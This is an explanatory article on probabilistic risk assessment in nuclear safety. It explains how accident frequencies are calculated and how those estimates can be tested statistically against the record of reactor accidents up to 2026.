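# How well probabilistic risk assessments have matched real accidents

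## What a probabilistic risk assessment calculates

A probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) calculates how often a complex system, such as a nuclear reactor or a spacecraft, will suffer a serious accident. Engineers use it when too few such accidents have happened to estimate the rate from them directly. They break the accident down into smaller failures that have been recorded, such as a pump that does not start or a valve that sticks, and combine the probabilities of those failures into one figure for the whole system. Reactor engineers outside the United States usually call the method probabilistic safety assessment (PSA), and chemical engineers call their version quantitative risk assessment (QRA).

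Reactor analysts have used probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) since 1975. They and analysts in other industries can now compare their estimates with decades of operating experience, but a fair comparison depends on knowing what they were estimating. Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking*, describe a PRA as an analysis that identifies the possible accidents, estimates the likelihood of each and works out the harm it would do. Most reactor PRAs stop at serious damage to the fuel in the core. Their main result is the core damage frequency, the expected number of such accidents per reactor-year (one reactor operating for one year). Some analysts also estimate the release of radioactive material and the harm to people nearby.

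### From small failures to an accident frequency

The analyst begins with an initiating event, the disturbance that starts an accident sequence. Suppose, for illustration, that a plant loses grid power 0.03 times a year, or about once every 33 years. It has two backup generators, either of which can run the cooling pumps alone, and each fails with probability 0.01 when needed. If both fail, the operators fail to restore power in time with probability 0.1.

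An event tree is a diagram that follows an initiating event forward through the success or failure of each safeguard. The tree here has three branches.

| What happens after the loss of grid power | Calculation | Frequency per year | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one generator works | 0.03 × 0.9999 | 0.029997 | Safe |
| Both generators fail, power returns in time | 0.03 × 0.0001 × 0.9 | 2.7 × 10⁻⁶ | Safe |
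| Both generators fail, power does not return in time | 0.03 × 0.0001 × 0.1 | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | Accident |

The figure of 0.0001 for the loss of both generators comes from a fault tree, a diagram that traces one failure back to the combinations of smaller failures that can cause it. The branches meet at "gates". The output of an AND gate fails only if every input fails, while the output of an OR gate fails if any input does. The two generators meet at an AND gate, so the analyst multiplies their failure probabilities, 0.01 × 0.01.

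Real systems mix the two kinds of gate. *PRA Basics for Regulatory Applications* (Calley and Knudsen, 2016), a course for US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) staff, uses an emergency cooling system as an example. Water leaves a single tank through a single manual valve, passes through either of two pump lines, each with a pump and a check valve, and then through any one of three motor-operated valves. The system has seven minimal cut sets, which are combinations of failures that stop the flow but would no longer do so if any one failure were removed. Two are single failures, either loss of the tank or a blocked manual valve. Four are pairs of failures, with one part from each pump line. The last is the failure of all three motor-operated valves.

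The analyst multiplies the probabilities within each combination, then adds the results across combinations. Adding double-counts cases where two combinations occur together, which hardly matters when failures are rare. Calley and Knudsen show that two independent combinations with probabilities of 0.01 and 0.03 add up to 0.04, while the exact answer is 0.0397. With probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6, the sum is 1.0 and the exact answer is 0.76. The analyst then adds across every accident branch of every event tree in the same way. According to Siu and colleagues, a typical reactor model has thousands or even millions of sequences that end in core damage, and the core damage frequency is the sum of their frequencies.

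The probability that A and B both happen is the probability of A times the probability of B *given that A has happened*. The second 0.01 in the generator example should therefore be the chance that one generator fails when the grid is down and the other generator has already failed. Calling the failures independent means assuming that neither event changes the remaining generator's chance of failing. Common-cause failure, in which one cause disables several supposedly redundant parts, violates that assumption.

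### What kind of claim the result is

The example's result, 3 × 10⁻⁷ a year, is a frequency, meaning the average number of accidents per year of operation. It corresponds to an average interval of about 3.3 million years, which is too long to observe at one plant. Siu and colleagues call such intervals "a theoretical concept". In practice, the frequency is used to calculate the probability of an accident over a given period. If accidents occur at random at a constant rate λ, the probability of at least one in a time t is 1 − e^(−λt), which is close to λt when λt is small. For the example plant, the probability over 40 years of operation is about 1.2 × 10⁻⁵.

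An accident is more likely across a large fleet than at a single reactor. Calley and Knudsen consider 100 reactors, each with a core damage frequency of 10⁻⁴ a year, operating for 40 years. The chance of at least one core damage accident among them is 33%. The actual number of accidents can also differ from the expected number by chance. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Perspective on NRC's PRA Policy Statement* (2006) gives a simpler example, in which 100 reactors at 10⁻³ a year have one expected accident in ten years. Under the random model just described, that fleet still has a 37% chance of no accident and a 26% chance of two or more.

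Siu and colleagues deny that PRAs predict the future. They compare a PRA to a model of two dice, which gives seven as the most likely total but does not predict that the next throw will be a seven. The comparison is sound for a single accident. A long record can still be evidence against a PRA, just as sevens on half of a thousand throws would be good reason to reject the dice model.

Because the analyst does not know the true accident rate, a full PRA gives a probability distribution for the rate. Siu and colleagues give an example in which the analyst puts 5% probability on a core damage frequency below 10⁻⁶ a year and 5% on one above 10⁻⁴. With a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale), the median is 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ and the mean is 2.7 × 10⁻⁵. An analyst could honestly report either to the public as the single estimate, although NRC guidance recommends the mean. More operating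 data would narrow this distribution but would not reduce the randomness of the accidents themselves, which remains even when the analyst knows the rate exactly.

### Three kinds of uncertainty

In guidance from 2017, the NRC divides the analyst's ignorance into uncertainty about parameters, about the model and about completeness.

Parameter uncertainty is uncertainty about the input values, such as how often the grid fails or how reliably a generator starts. Analysts give each input a probability distribution, and software carries these distributions through the calculation. This step is well understood, but analysts can underestimate the accident frequency if they treat related inputs as independent. Suppose the generators' failure probability is equally likely to be 0.001 or 0.019, which still averages 0.01. Both generators are the same type, so the same value applies to both. The average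 of the squared probability is then 1.81 × 10⁻⁴ instead of 1 × 10⁻⁴, and the mean accident frequency rises from 3 × 10⁻⁷ to 5.4 × 10⁻⁷ a year. The NRC warns analysts to account for this link wherever one set of data supplies several inputs.

Model uncertainty arises where experts have not agreed on how to represent some part of the plant. The NRC's examples include how a coolant pump's seals behave after losing cooling, how to estimate operator errors, and whether a safety function needs one pump or two. Such choices can affect the result more than uncertainty about the inputs does. If the plant in the example turned out to need both generators, the AND gate would become an OR gate, the probability of losing backup power would rise from 0.0001 to 0.0199, and the accident frequency would be 6 × 10⁻⁵ a year, about 200 times the original figure. Analysts could in principle weight the alternative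 models and average their results, but most pick one model and test how much the result changes under another.

Completeness uncertainty is uncertainty about accident scenarios that the analysis leaves out. Analysts omit some scenarios knowingly. For example, a plant may have no earthquake analysis, or its PRA may cover full-power operation but not shutdown. Analysts also have no agreed method for modelling some influences, such as ageing and the quality of the organisation. Other scenarios are missing because nobody has thought of them. Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues (2002) state in *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* that a fault tree contains only the faults "assessed to be realistic by the analyst". A PRA adds up the sequences it includes, so omissions make the total too low unless pessimistic assumptions elsewhere compensate. Analysts can calculate an upper bound for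 a known gap, but for unknown ones the NRC relies on safety margins and other protections outside the PRA.

Analysts routinely assign probability distributions only to parameter uncertainty. The range published with an accident frequency therefore usually applies only to a given model and list of scenarios, and the true rate can lie well outside it.

### Origins and spread

*WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel, 2016) traces attempts to calculate accident probabilities to a 1953 memorandum at Hanford, the American plutonium works, whose chief statistician proposed treating a disaster as a chain of small malfunctions and estimating the probability of each. Within eight months General Electric, which ran the site, found that its staff could not imagine all the paths to failure. Bell Telephone Laboratories first used the fault tree in 1962, on the launch control system of the Minuteman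 missile (Rausand, 2005). In the mid-1960s a contractor to the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, estimated the probability of a catastrophic reactor accident at between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻¹⁶ a year. The commission found these figures too optimistic to use. It tried again in 1972 with a team of more than 50 people under Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at MIT. Their Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was the first full PRA of nuclear power plants and was based on a detailed analysis of two reactors. In 1978 reviewers led by the physicist Hal Lewis praised the study's methods but judged that it had understated its uncertainties. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and warned against uncritical use of the study's absolute risk estimates.

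Stamatelatos and colleagues recount that a calculation early in the Apollo programme gave such a low chance of landing astronauts on the Moon and bringing them home that NASA gave up on quantifying risk. It returned to the method only after it lost the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. By 2016, NASA listed nuclear power, aerospace, transport, chemicals and medicine as fields with successful PRAs, and its analysts were writing a guide for offshore oil and gas. Dam engineers have adapted event trees to floods, earthquakes and leaks through the embankment.

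### Three uses of the result

The NRC's 1979 warning was about using a PRA to estimate the absolute frequency of accidents. Regulators need that figure whenever they hold a plant to a numerical limit. Calley and Knudsen give the NRC's objective as a core damage frequency below 10⁻⁴ a year. The absolute frequency is also the PRA result most sensitive to error, because errors multiply along an accident sequence. If each of the four numbers in the generator example were too low by a factor of three, the accident frequency would be too low by a factor of 81.

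Ranking a plant's weaknesses requires less accurate numbers. Suppose that every part of the emergency cooling system described above fails with probability 0.001. The tank and the manual valve then account for 99.8% of the system's failure probability, and the other five combinations account for the rest. If the true figure for every part were 0.01, the system would fail ten times as often, but the tank and the valve would still account for 98%. An engineer with money for one improvement would choose the same one either way. EPRI (2026), the American electricity industry's research institute, teaches analysts to use the minimal combinations to find a system's vulnerable points and measure how much each part matters.

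Rankings have changed what regulators do. Before the Reactor Safety Study, engineers concentrated on the rupture of a large coolant pipe. Siu and colleagues credit the study with showing that a small break could contribute more to the total risk. They also report that PRA findings prompted the NRC's 1988 station blackout rule, which requires a plant to keep its core cool for a set period after losing both the grid and its backup generators. However, a ranking cannot include a scenario that is missing from the PRA.

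Engineers also use PRAs to compare two designs, or one plant before and after a change. Errors that affect both sides equally cancel in the comparison. If the grid in the example really failed 0.3 times a year, the estimate of 3 × 10⁻⁷ would be ten times too low, but a change that halved the chance of restoring power too late would still halve the accident frequency. Errors in the part that differs between the designs still distort the comparison. Adding a third generator with the same failure probability of 0.01 would make the calculated accident frequency 100 times lower, a much larger reduction than faster restoration of power would give. That advantage depends entirely on assuming that the third generator fails independently of the other two.

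## How an estimate of a rare accident can be tested

If an analyst estimates a plant's accident frequency at 10⁻⁵ a year and the plant has an accident the next year, the estimate may still have been right, especially if the plant is one of several hundred. Forty years without an accident would not confirm the estimate either, because a plant with a true frequency of 10⁻³, a hundred times higher, has a 96% chance of running that long without one.

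A single accident lets analysts compare its causes with those in the PRA, but testing the estimated frequency takes a longer record. Siu and colleagues argue that an accident does not show that a PRA is right if it follows the most likely sequence, or necessarily show that it is wrong if it follows an unlikely one. They recommend comparing the actual chain of failures with those in the model to see whether the model left it out.

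### Counting accidents against the prediction

The previous section's model of random accidents at a constant rate λ also gives the probability of exactly n accidents in a total exposure T. This is the Poisson formula:

P(n) = (λT)ⁿ e^(−λT) / n!

The exposure is measured in unit-years (one reactor, dam or plant operating for one year), and λT is the expected number of accidents. The formula assumes that the rate is constant, that an accident in one period does not change the chance of one in another, and that no two accidents happen at the same instant. Under these assumptions, about 63% of the gaps between accidents are shorter than the average gap, so two or three accidents close together are weak evidence that the rate has risen.

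One plant's record is too short for this test, so testers pool many plants. They multiply each plant's estimated frequency by the years it has run and add the results. If the estimates are right and accidents at different plants are independent, the total number of accidents follows the Poisson formula with this sum in place of λT. Pooling tests calibration, the agreement between stated and observed frequencies over many estimates.

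Siu and colleagues add up recent estimates for American reactors and get about 5 × 10⁻³ core damage accidents a year for the whole fleet, or 0.05 in a decade. If those estimates are right, the probability of a decade without an accident is 95%. If every one of them is ten times too low, the probability is still 61%, so a decade without an accident is only weak evidence that the estimates are right. Two accidents in a decade would be strong evidence against the estimates, because if they were right, that would happen only about once in 800 decades.

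The pooled total can hide offsetting errors, with some plants rated too dangerous and others too safe. The plants with the highest estimates also dominate the total. In a fleet with 99 plants at 10⁻⁶ a year and one at 10⁻⁴, that one plant contributes about half of the expected accidents, and the test is a weak check on the estimates for the other 99.

### What a record without accidents can support

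If no accidents occur (n = 0), the formula reduces to e^(−λT), which falls to 5% when λT reaches 3. After T unit-years without an accident, a tester can reject any rate above 3/T at 95% confidence. Supporting a rate below 10⁻⁵ a year takes 300,000 unit-years, or 750 years of operation by a fleet of 400 units. If one accident occurs during the test, the requirement rises to about 474,000 unit-years.

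Raju (2014), in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, applied this reasoning to India, whose reactors had run for 394 reactor-years without a major accident. Officials had cited this record as proof of safety. Raju calculated that it gives only 33% confidence that the accident rate is below one per 1,000 reactor-years. By the 3/T rule, the 95% upper limit is one accident per 131 reactor-years. He made the same objection to the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which estimated one core damage accident per 20,000 reactor-years and called some 200 reactor-years without melted fuel "significant". If the accident rate had been twenty times that estimate, there would still have been an 82% chance of no accident in 200 reactor-years.

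Much less experience is enough to cast doubt on a low estimate. If the true rate were 10⁻⁵ a year, the chance of even one accident in 4,000 unit-years would be only 4%, so a single accident would suggest that the estimate is too low.

### Comparing two rates

A result that has a 4% chance under an estimate counts against that estimate only if some other plausible rate makes the result more likely. Suppose a fleet has had one accident in 4,000 unit-years. At a rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴ per unit-year, the expected number of accidents is 1.2, and the probability of exactly one is 0.36. At 10⁻⁵, the expected number is 0.04, and the probability of exactly one is 0.038. The record is therefore about nine times as likely at the higher rate. No other rate would raise this ratio much, since even the best-fitting rate, 2.5 × 10⁻⁴, makes the record only 9.6 times as likely as 10⁻⁵ does.

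Bayes' theorem combines this ratio with what the tester believed beforehand, so two people can reason correctly from the same accident and still favour different rates. Someone who began with even odds between the two rates should now favour the higher one by nine to one, while a tester who had good engineering reasons to favour 10⁻⁵ by twenty to one should still favour it by about two to one.

The tester begins with a probability distribution over all possible rates, called the prior. A convenient family of priors has two parameters, *a* and *b*, which act like *a* accidents already seen in *b* unit-years. After n accidents in T unit-years, the mean estimate of the rate is (a + n)/(b + T). Siu and colleagues describe three such priors that analysts use when they do not want to commit themselves in advance, and Raju uses a fourth, which treats all rates as equally likely. The table applies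 all four to two invented records.

| Prior | a | b | Mean rate after 1 accident in 4,000 unit-years | Mean rate after 6 accidents in 15,000 unit-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to 1/λ | 0 | 0 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Jeffreys (proportional to 1/√λ) | 0.5 | 0 | 3.8 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Flat | 1 | 0 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.7 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Constrained to a mean of 10⁻⁵ | 0.5 | 50,000 | 2.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ |

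The choice of prior changes the estimate by a factor of 18 when there has been one accident, and still by a factor of almost five when there have been six. Siu and colleagues warn that such priors suit large bodies of data, where the prior hardly matters, and that a decision based on a few accidents needs a prior built from actual knowledge. For a reactor, much of that knowledge is in the PRA. But a tester who uses a confident PRA as the prior will get an estimate close to the PRA's own, and will learn little about whether the PRA was right.

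### Choices that change the answer

The accidents in the count must match the accidents in the estimate. If a PRA defines core damage as overheating that is expected to damage the fuel severely, a tester who counts only melted cores will count too few accidents. The choice of plants matters as much. Siu and colleagues collected estimates from five publications that appeared in the two years after the 2011 accident at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan. The rates ranged from 10⁻⁴ to 2 × 10⁻³ per reactor-year, and the highest came from counting only boiling-water reactors with the same broad type of containment as those at Fukushima. Choosing the comparison group after an accident, to fit the plants that had it, raises the rate.

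Estimates are also harder to test when accidents share a cause. One tsunami led to core damage in three reactors at Fukushima, so *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) gives the world total as three to five events, depending on how they are counted. Raju counts each reactor, because each contributed its own years to the exposure. His method gives the right average rate but exaggerates the strength of the evidence, because the Poisson formula assumes that accidents are independent. At a rate of 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year, 0.15 accidents would be expected in 15,000 reactor-years, and the chance of three or more independent accidents would be about 1 in 2,000. If accidents came only in threes, each set caused by one flood, the same average rate would mean 0.05 expected floods, and the chance of three or more accidents would be about 5%.

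Exchangeability is the assumption that different plants and periods can be pooled as if they shared one accident rate. Applying the worldwide number of accidents per reactor-year to a particular plant relies on this assumption. Siu and colleagues reject it for reactors because PRA estimates for American plants alone differ by more than a factor of ten. The pooled test described above does not need the assumption because it uses a separate estimate for each plant. Each estimate only has to fit the plant as it was during the years counted.

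Raju's main result shows how much can depend on this assumption. He used a flat prior and the worldwide record of six or eight core damage accidents, depending on how Fukushima is counted, to test the manufacturers' figures for three new reactor designs, which ranged from 10⁻⁷ to 7 × 10⁻⁷ per reactor-year. He found a probability of no more than 3 × 10⁻¹⁸ that the true rate was as low as any of these figures. The calculation is sound for the reactors that produced the record, but most of those were older designs.

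Raju then let the accident rate fall exponentially as the industry gained experience, and the highest of the probabilities was still only about 10⁻¹¹. But this version limits the total improvement to a factor of 50. That would lower a rate of a few accidents per 10,000 reactor-years to roughly 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year, which is still more than ten times the manufacturers' highest figure. The limit therefore nearly rules out their figures before any data are used. Raju's test is strong evidence against such low rates for reactors in general, but whether it refutes them for a new design depends on how much safer that design could be.

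The accident record also partly describes equipment and procedures that no longer exist, because engineers altered reactors after each major accident. But discounting every accident because its cause has since been fixed would leave no evidence that could count against a PRA. It is fairer to compare accidents with the estimates analysts made beforehand for the plants as they then were. Lower estimates do not prove that the risk has fallen. Siu and colleagues put the total for a fleet of 100 American reactors at about 10⁻² a year in the mid-1990s, twice the recent figure, and attribute the drop partly to better plants and partly to changes in the models.

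Accident records also have gaps. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015), a statistical study of nuclear accidents, notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency publishes no historical database of events rated on its severity scale. It also cites a statement by the chairman of the World Association of Nuclear Operators that the industry often under-reports how severe accidents are. Missing accidents make the observed rate too low, because the years of operation are still counted. Counting one unreported accident in 300,000 unit-years with no recorded accidents would raise the 95% limit from 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ to 1.6 × 10⁻⁵.

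Calculations prompted by an accident err the other way and overestimate the rate, because the record they use ends with that accident. Under the Poisson model, a rate calculated immediately after the sixth accident is on average 20% too high, and one calculated immediately after the second is on average double the true rate.

### Checking the inputs separately

Because direct tests are weak, analysts also test parts of the calculation. *Validity and validation of safety-related quantitative risk analysis* (Goerlandt, Khakzad and Reniers, 2017) found that academics had studied the validity of such analyses much less than one would expect from how widely the analyses are used.

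The inputs are the easiest part to check, because small failures are common. If a plant loses grid power 0.03 times a year, as in the previous section's example, a hundred such plants should lose it about 30 times in a decade. A count below 20 or above 41 would be good evidence that the 0.03 rate was wrong. Generators that fail to start with probability 0.01 should fail about 100 times in 10,000 test starts, give or take 20.

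These checks do not test how the analyst combined the inputs. If the two generators fail independently, both will fail in about one of every 10,000 joint starts. The amount of testing that measures the single failure rate to within 20% would therefore produce only about one joint failure. Testers may also have to estimate how often a system was called on. Analysts in an early American programme counted failures from plant reports but had to estimate the number of demands (Sattison, 2004, *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*).

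### Precursors

A precursor is an event that removes some of the safeguards against an accident without causing one. If the example plant loses grid power and one generator fails, an accident will follow only if the other generator also fails and power does not return in time. The probability of that is 0.01 × 0.1, or 10⁻³. A fleet of 100 such plants should have a precursor like this about once in 17 years, but an accident only about once in 33,000 years. If precursors happened ten times as often as predicted, analysts could find out within decades.

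The NRC has run a precursor programme since 1979. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2018 Annual Report* (2019), plants were filing 300 to 400 event reports a year, and an initial screening typically removed 70 to 85% of them. For each remaining event, analysts enter the observed failures into a PRA model of the plant and calculate the probability of core damage given those failures. They generally count an event as a precursor if this probability is at least 10⁻⁶. Adding these probabilities and dividing by the reactor-years gives an estimate of core damage frequency based on far more events than a count of accidents.

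The programme's first report covered 1969 to 1979. According to Sattison, its analysts examined about 19,400 event reports, found 169 precursors and estimated 2.3 × 10⁻³ severe core damage accidents per reactor-year. For 1980 and 1981 the estimate was 1.6 × 10⁻⁴, about 14 times lower. The earlier estimate depended partly on the accident record, since the NRC lists the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island among its three largest contributors. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Precursors to potential severe core damage accidents*, the report on the later period, found that failures had become less frequent in most categories but could not show that every decrease was statistically significant. Sattison advises against inferring a long-term trend from the reports, because the NRC repeatedly changed its selection rules and its models.

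A few events can also dominate a precursor estimate. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) lists 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, and two of them account for about 65% of the total risk.

The larger limitation is that the remaining probability comes from a PRA. In the example, a count of precursors tests how often the grid and the first generator fail together. It does not test the 0.01 for the second generator, which may not be independent of the first, or the 0.1 for restoring power. The NRC therefore calls the programme a "partial check" on the accident sequences that PRAs rank highest. Precursors can also reveal a failure that no analyst had included, which checking existing inputs cannot do.

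### Recalculating an old estimate

Analysts can also redo an old estimate using what they have learned since, as NASA did for the early space shuttle flights. This can expose a large error even if no accident happened. If the example plant turned out to need both generators, for instance, a recalculation would show that the original estimate was too low by a factor of 200. Analysts can also change one assumption at a time to find out which mistake mattered most.

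Comparing an old estimate with a recalculation from a newer model gives the old estimate's error relative to present knowledge. The new model may share faults and omissions with the old one. If the new knowledge came from an accident, the recalculation will agree better with that accident partly because the analysts used what they learned from it, so the agreement is not independent evidence that the new model is right.

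### Independent teams

Two teams can assess the same plant independently and compare their results. *Validation of Dynamic Risk Analysis Supporting Integrated Operations Across Systems* (2019) calls a comparison of parallel analyses a "benchmark" and distinguishes it from a "reality check" against operating experience and from peer review by technical experts. Peer reviewers can find some mistakes and omissions, but their approval does not measure the accident rate.

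A benchmark measures how much an estimate depends on who does the analysis. Aven (2012) distinguishes reliability, which is consistency between analysts, methods and procedures, from validity, which is success in measuring the intended quantity. Teams can agree and still be wrong if they use the same failure data or overlook the same scenario. The NRC found that core damage frequencies from its own plant models were within 15 to 20% of the plant owners' figures. Both sides used PRA methods on the same plants, and Siu and colleagues report that the uncertainty range of a full PRA typically spans a factor of ten or more. The match is therefore good evidence that the models were consistent, but not that the true frequency is within 20% of either estimate.

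If two teams estimate the same accident frequency and their answers differ by a factor of 100, at least one answer is wrong by a factor of ten or more.

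## Reactor estimates and the accident record

The earliest probability estimates for reactor accidents came from judgement. In 1957 Brookhaven National Laboratory told the US Congress that an accident could cause 3,400 deaths and $7 billion in property damage if a reactor lost its coolant and both the emergency cooling and the containment failed. The Atomic Energy Commission polled experts and put the probability in the range of 10⁻⁶ per reactor-year. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, it also admitted that "no one knows now or will ever know" the exact figure. In 1966 General Electric also reached one in a million, by multiplying the failure probabilities of three major subsystems. Raju reports that the company reasoned that each would fail once in a hundred years and that a catastrophe required all three to fail.

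### The 1975 estimate

The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 gave the first estimate detailed enough to test, about one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years (5 × 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year). It did not quantify the risk from earthquakes or from fires and floods inside the plant, so its total was incomplete.

The Lewis review of 1978 criticised the study's error bounds. According to the NRC, the reviewers could not determine whether the accident probabilities were high or low, and Lewis said the same in an interview on *Nuclear Reactors*, an episode of The MacNeil/Lehrer Report. The reviewers also found the study's reasoning hard for outsiders to follow and complained that its staff had ignored or evaded some sound criticisms.

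In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its support for the study's overall risk figures but not for its method. By 1985 the agency had used plant owners' PRAs in deciding to let the Indian Point reactors near New York keep running.

Some in the industry thought the study had overestimated the risk. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study* concluded that the study's mean was most likely 12 times too high and at worst a little under four times too low. It also concluded, as Lewis had, that the study understated its uncertainty, and judged the error bars too narrow by a factor of 13.

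The accident at Three Mile Island came in March 1979, two months after the NRC's statement. Totals in *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*, by a group at ETH Zurich (Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, 2018), imply that American reactors had run for about 860 reactor-years before 1980. At the study's rate, the chance of an accident in that time was about 4%. At the rate Science Applications preferred, one in 240,000, it was about 0.4%. Both percentages make the estimates look somewhat worse than they should because the count stops just after the accident, so a longer record gives a fairer test.

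### The count up to 2026

Later American PRAs give the same average as the 1975 estimate. Siu and colleagues collected plant owners' estimates for 61 reactors, most of them from 2008 or later. The mean and the median were both about 5 × 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year, and the range ran from about 4 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴. They consider the match with 1975 largely a coincidence, since the newer figures include earthquakes, fires and floods. Because the averages match, one calculation can still test both the 1975 estimate and the newer ones against the accident record.

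Raju gives a world total of 15,247 reactor-years at the end of 2012. Adding fourteen years with slightly more than 400 reactors gives about 21,000 by the end of 2026. For the United States, updating the ETH total of 4,300 in 2018 gives about 5,200, using the 95 reactors reported in Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*. No commercial reactor has had a core damage accident since Fukushima.

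| Record | Reactor-years | Accidents predicted at 5 × 10⁻⁵ | Accidents observed | Chance of at least that many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, count by Siu and colleagues | 3,840 | 0.19 | 1 | 17% |
| United States, to end of 2026 | 5,200 | 0.26 | 1 | 23% |
| World, to 2012, Fukushima counted once | 15,400 | 0.77 | 3 | 4% |
| World, to 2012, Fukushima's units counted separately | 15,400 | 0.77 | 5 | 0.1% |
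| World, to end of 2026, Fukushima counted once | 21,000 | 1.05 | 3 | 9% |
| World, to end of 2026, Fukushima's units counted separately | 21,000 | 1.05 | 5 | 0.4% |

The American record is consistent with the American estimates, but it would also be consistent with much higher ones. At five times the estimated rate, the expected number of accidents by 2026 would be 1.3, and one accident would be the most likely result. Siu and colleagues estimated the American rate from the single accident alone and got about 3 × 10⁻⁴, with a 90% range from 10⁻⁵ to 8 × 10⁻⁴.

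The worldwide result depends on whether Fukushima counts as one accident or three. If it counts as one, there had been three accidents by 2026. That total is about three times as likely at the best-fitting rate as at 5 × 10⁻⁵, which is weak evidence against the lower rate. If it counts as three, the total is five, and five independent accidents would be 47 times as likely at the best-fitting rate for that total as at 5 × 10⁻⁵. But the damage at Fukushima had a single cause, so the total of three better reflects the strength of the evidence. It gives a rate of 1.4 × 10⁻⁴, with a 90% interval from 3.9 × 10⁻⁵ to 3.7 × 10⁻⁴. The American average is near the bottom of that interval. The world's reactors may have been nearly as safe as American PRAs estimate American reactors to be, or they may have had accidents about seven times as often.

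Chernobyl complicates the comparison, because no American PRA covered a reactor of its type. Without Eastern Europe, which accounts for 2,300 reactor-years in the ETH count, there were two accidents, against about 0.9 predicted. If the predicted rate were correct, the chance of two or more accidents would be nearly one in four.

Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014), in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, put the true risk in 1975 at 4 to 10 times the Reactor Safety Study's estimate. The factor of 4 comes from three accidents in about 15,000 reactor-years, and the longer record lowers that factor to about 3. The factor of 10 comes from the two accidents in the first 4,000 reactor-years. That period ends soon after Chernobyl, so it exaggerates the rate.

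They also argue that the study was about right for the risks it accounted for. In their view, Three Mile Island and Chernobyl resulted from instrument problems and operator actions that PRAs of the time did not model. Excluding those two leaves only Fukushima, or one accident in 15,000 reactor-years, which is close to the study's one in 20,000. However, a single accident is consistent with a very wide range of rates, and Benjamin and colleagues acknowledge that some would class Fukushima as an underappreciated risk too.

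### Which accidents belong in the count

Siu and colleagues' collection of rates published after Fukushima shows which accidents each author counted.

| Estimate | Rate per reactor-year | Accidents counted | Reactor-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cochran (2011), all power reactors | 8 × 10⁻⁴ | 11: Fukushima 1–3, Chernobyl, Three Mile Island, Greifswald 5, Saint-Laurent A-1 and A-2, Chapelcross 2, Fermi 1, Sodium Reactor Experiment | 14,400 |
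| Cochran (2011), boiling-water reactors with Mark I or II containments | 2 × 10⁻³ | 3: Fukushima 1–3 | 1,900 |
| Cochran (2012), all power reactors | 4 × 10⁻⁴ | 6: Fukushima 1–3, Chernobyl, Three Mile Island, Fermi 1 | 15,400 |
| Gallucci (2012), US inland sites | 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 6: Fukushima 1–3, Chernobyl, Three Mile Island, Saint-Laurent A-2; also US precursors | 14,000 |
| Gallucci (2012), coastal sites worldwide | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | The same | 14,000 |
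| Kaiser (2012), all power reactors | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 3: Fukushima (once), Chernobyl, Three Mile Island | – |
| Lelieveld, Kunkel and Lawrence (2012), all power reactors | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 4: Fukushima 1–3, Chernobyl | 14,500 |

Some of these figures depend on a further judgement. Siu and colleagues calculated the 2012 Cochran rate themselves, after dropping events that Cochran had marked as questionable. Lelieveld and colleagues started from 3 × 10⁻⁴ and lowered it because they thought it was biased upwards. Kaiser's 95% interval, from 4.4 × 10⁻⁵ to 6.2 × 10⁻⁴, just includes the American PRA average.

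For reactors worldwide, most of the spread comes from whether small or experimental reactors and minor melts are counted. Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018), in *Open Comprehensive Nuclear Events Database*, argue for leaving both out. At Saint-Laurent in France, 50 kg of more than 100 tonnes of fuel melted in 1969, and the fuel in one of more than 1,000 channels melted in 1980. At Greifswald in East Germany, 10 to 30 fuel elements overheated in 1989 but, according to Wheatley and colleagues, did not melt. Raju includes all three events and describes Greifswald as a partial meltdown.

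The ETH group counts only melts of at least about 1% of the core, which leaves five damaged reactors at three sites. This threshold is the better match for a PRA because the American PRA standard defines core damage as severe damage to enough of the fuel that its release could harm the health of people off the site. A melt of 50 kg in 100 tonnes is a much smaller event. The events the ETH group leaves out are still useful as precursors.

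### The regulator's reply

The NRC does not accept accident counts as a substitute for a plant's own PRA. In 2015 a member of the public objected that the owner of the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had not based its core damage frequency on experience. The staff replied that worldwide statistics do not reflect differences in design, procedures and regulation, or the lessons of past accidents. Siu and colleagues make the same objection to exchangeability.

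The reply succeeds for a decision about one plant, because a world average is the same for a plant that its owner rates at 4 × 10⁻⁶ as for one rated at 10⁻⁴. The average also cannot show how much a new pump or a better flood barrier would help.

Variation among plants does not explain why the world has had more accidents than the American average predicts, because the expected total depends only on the average rate. A fleet split evenly between plants with rates of 9 × 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁵ has the same expected total as one in which every plant has a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵. To attribute the gap to differences between plants, the NRC would have to show that plants outside the United States were more dangerous on average, as some of them plausibly were.

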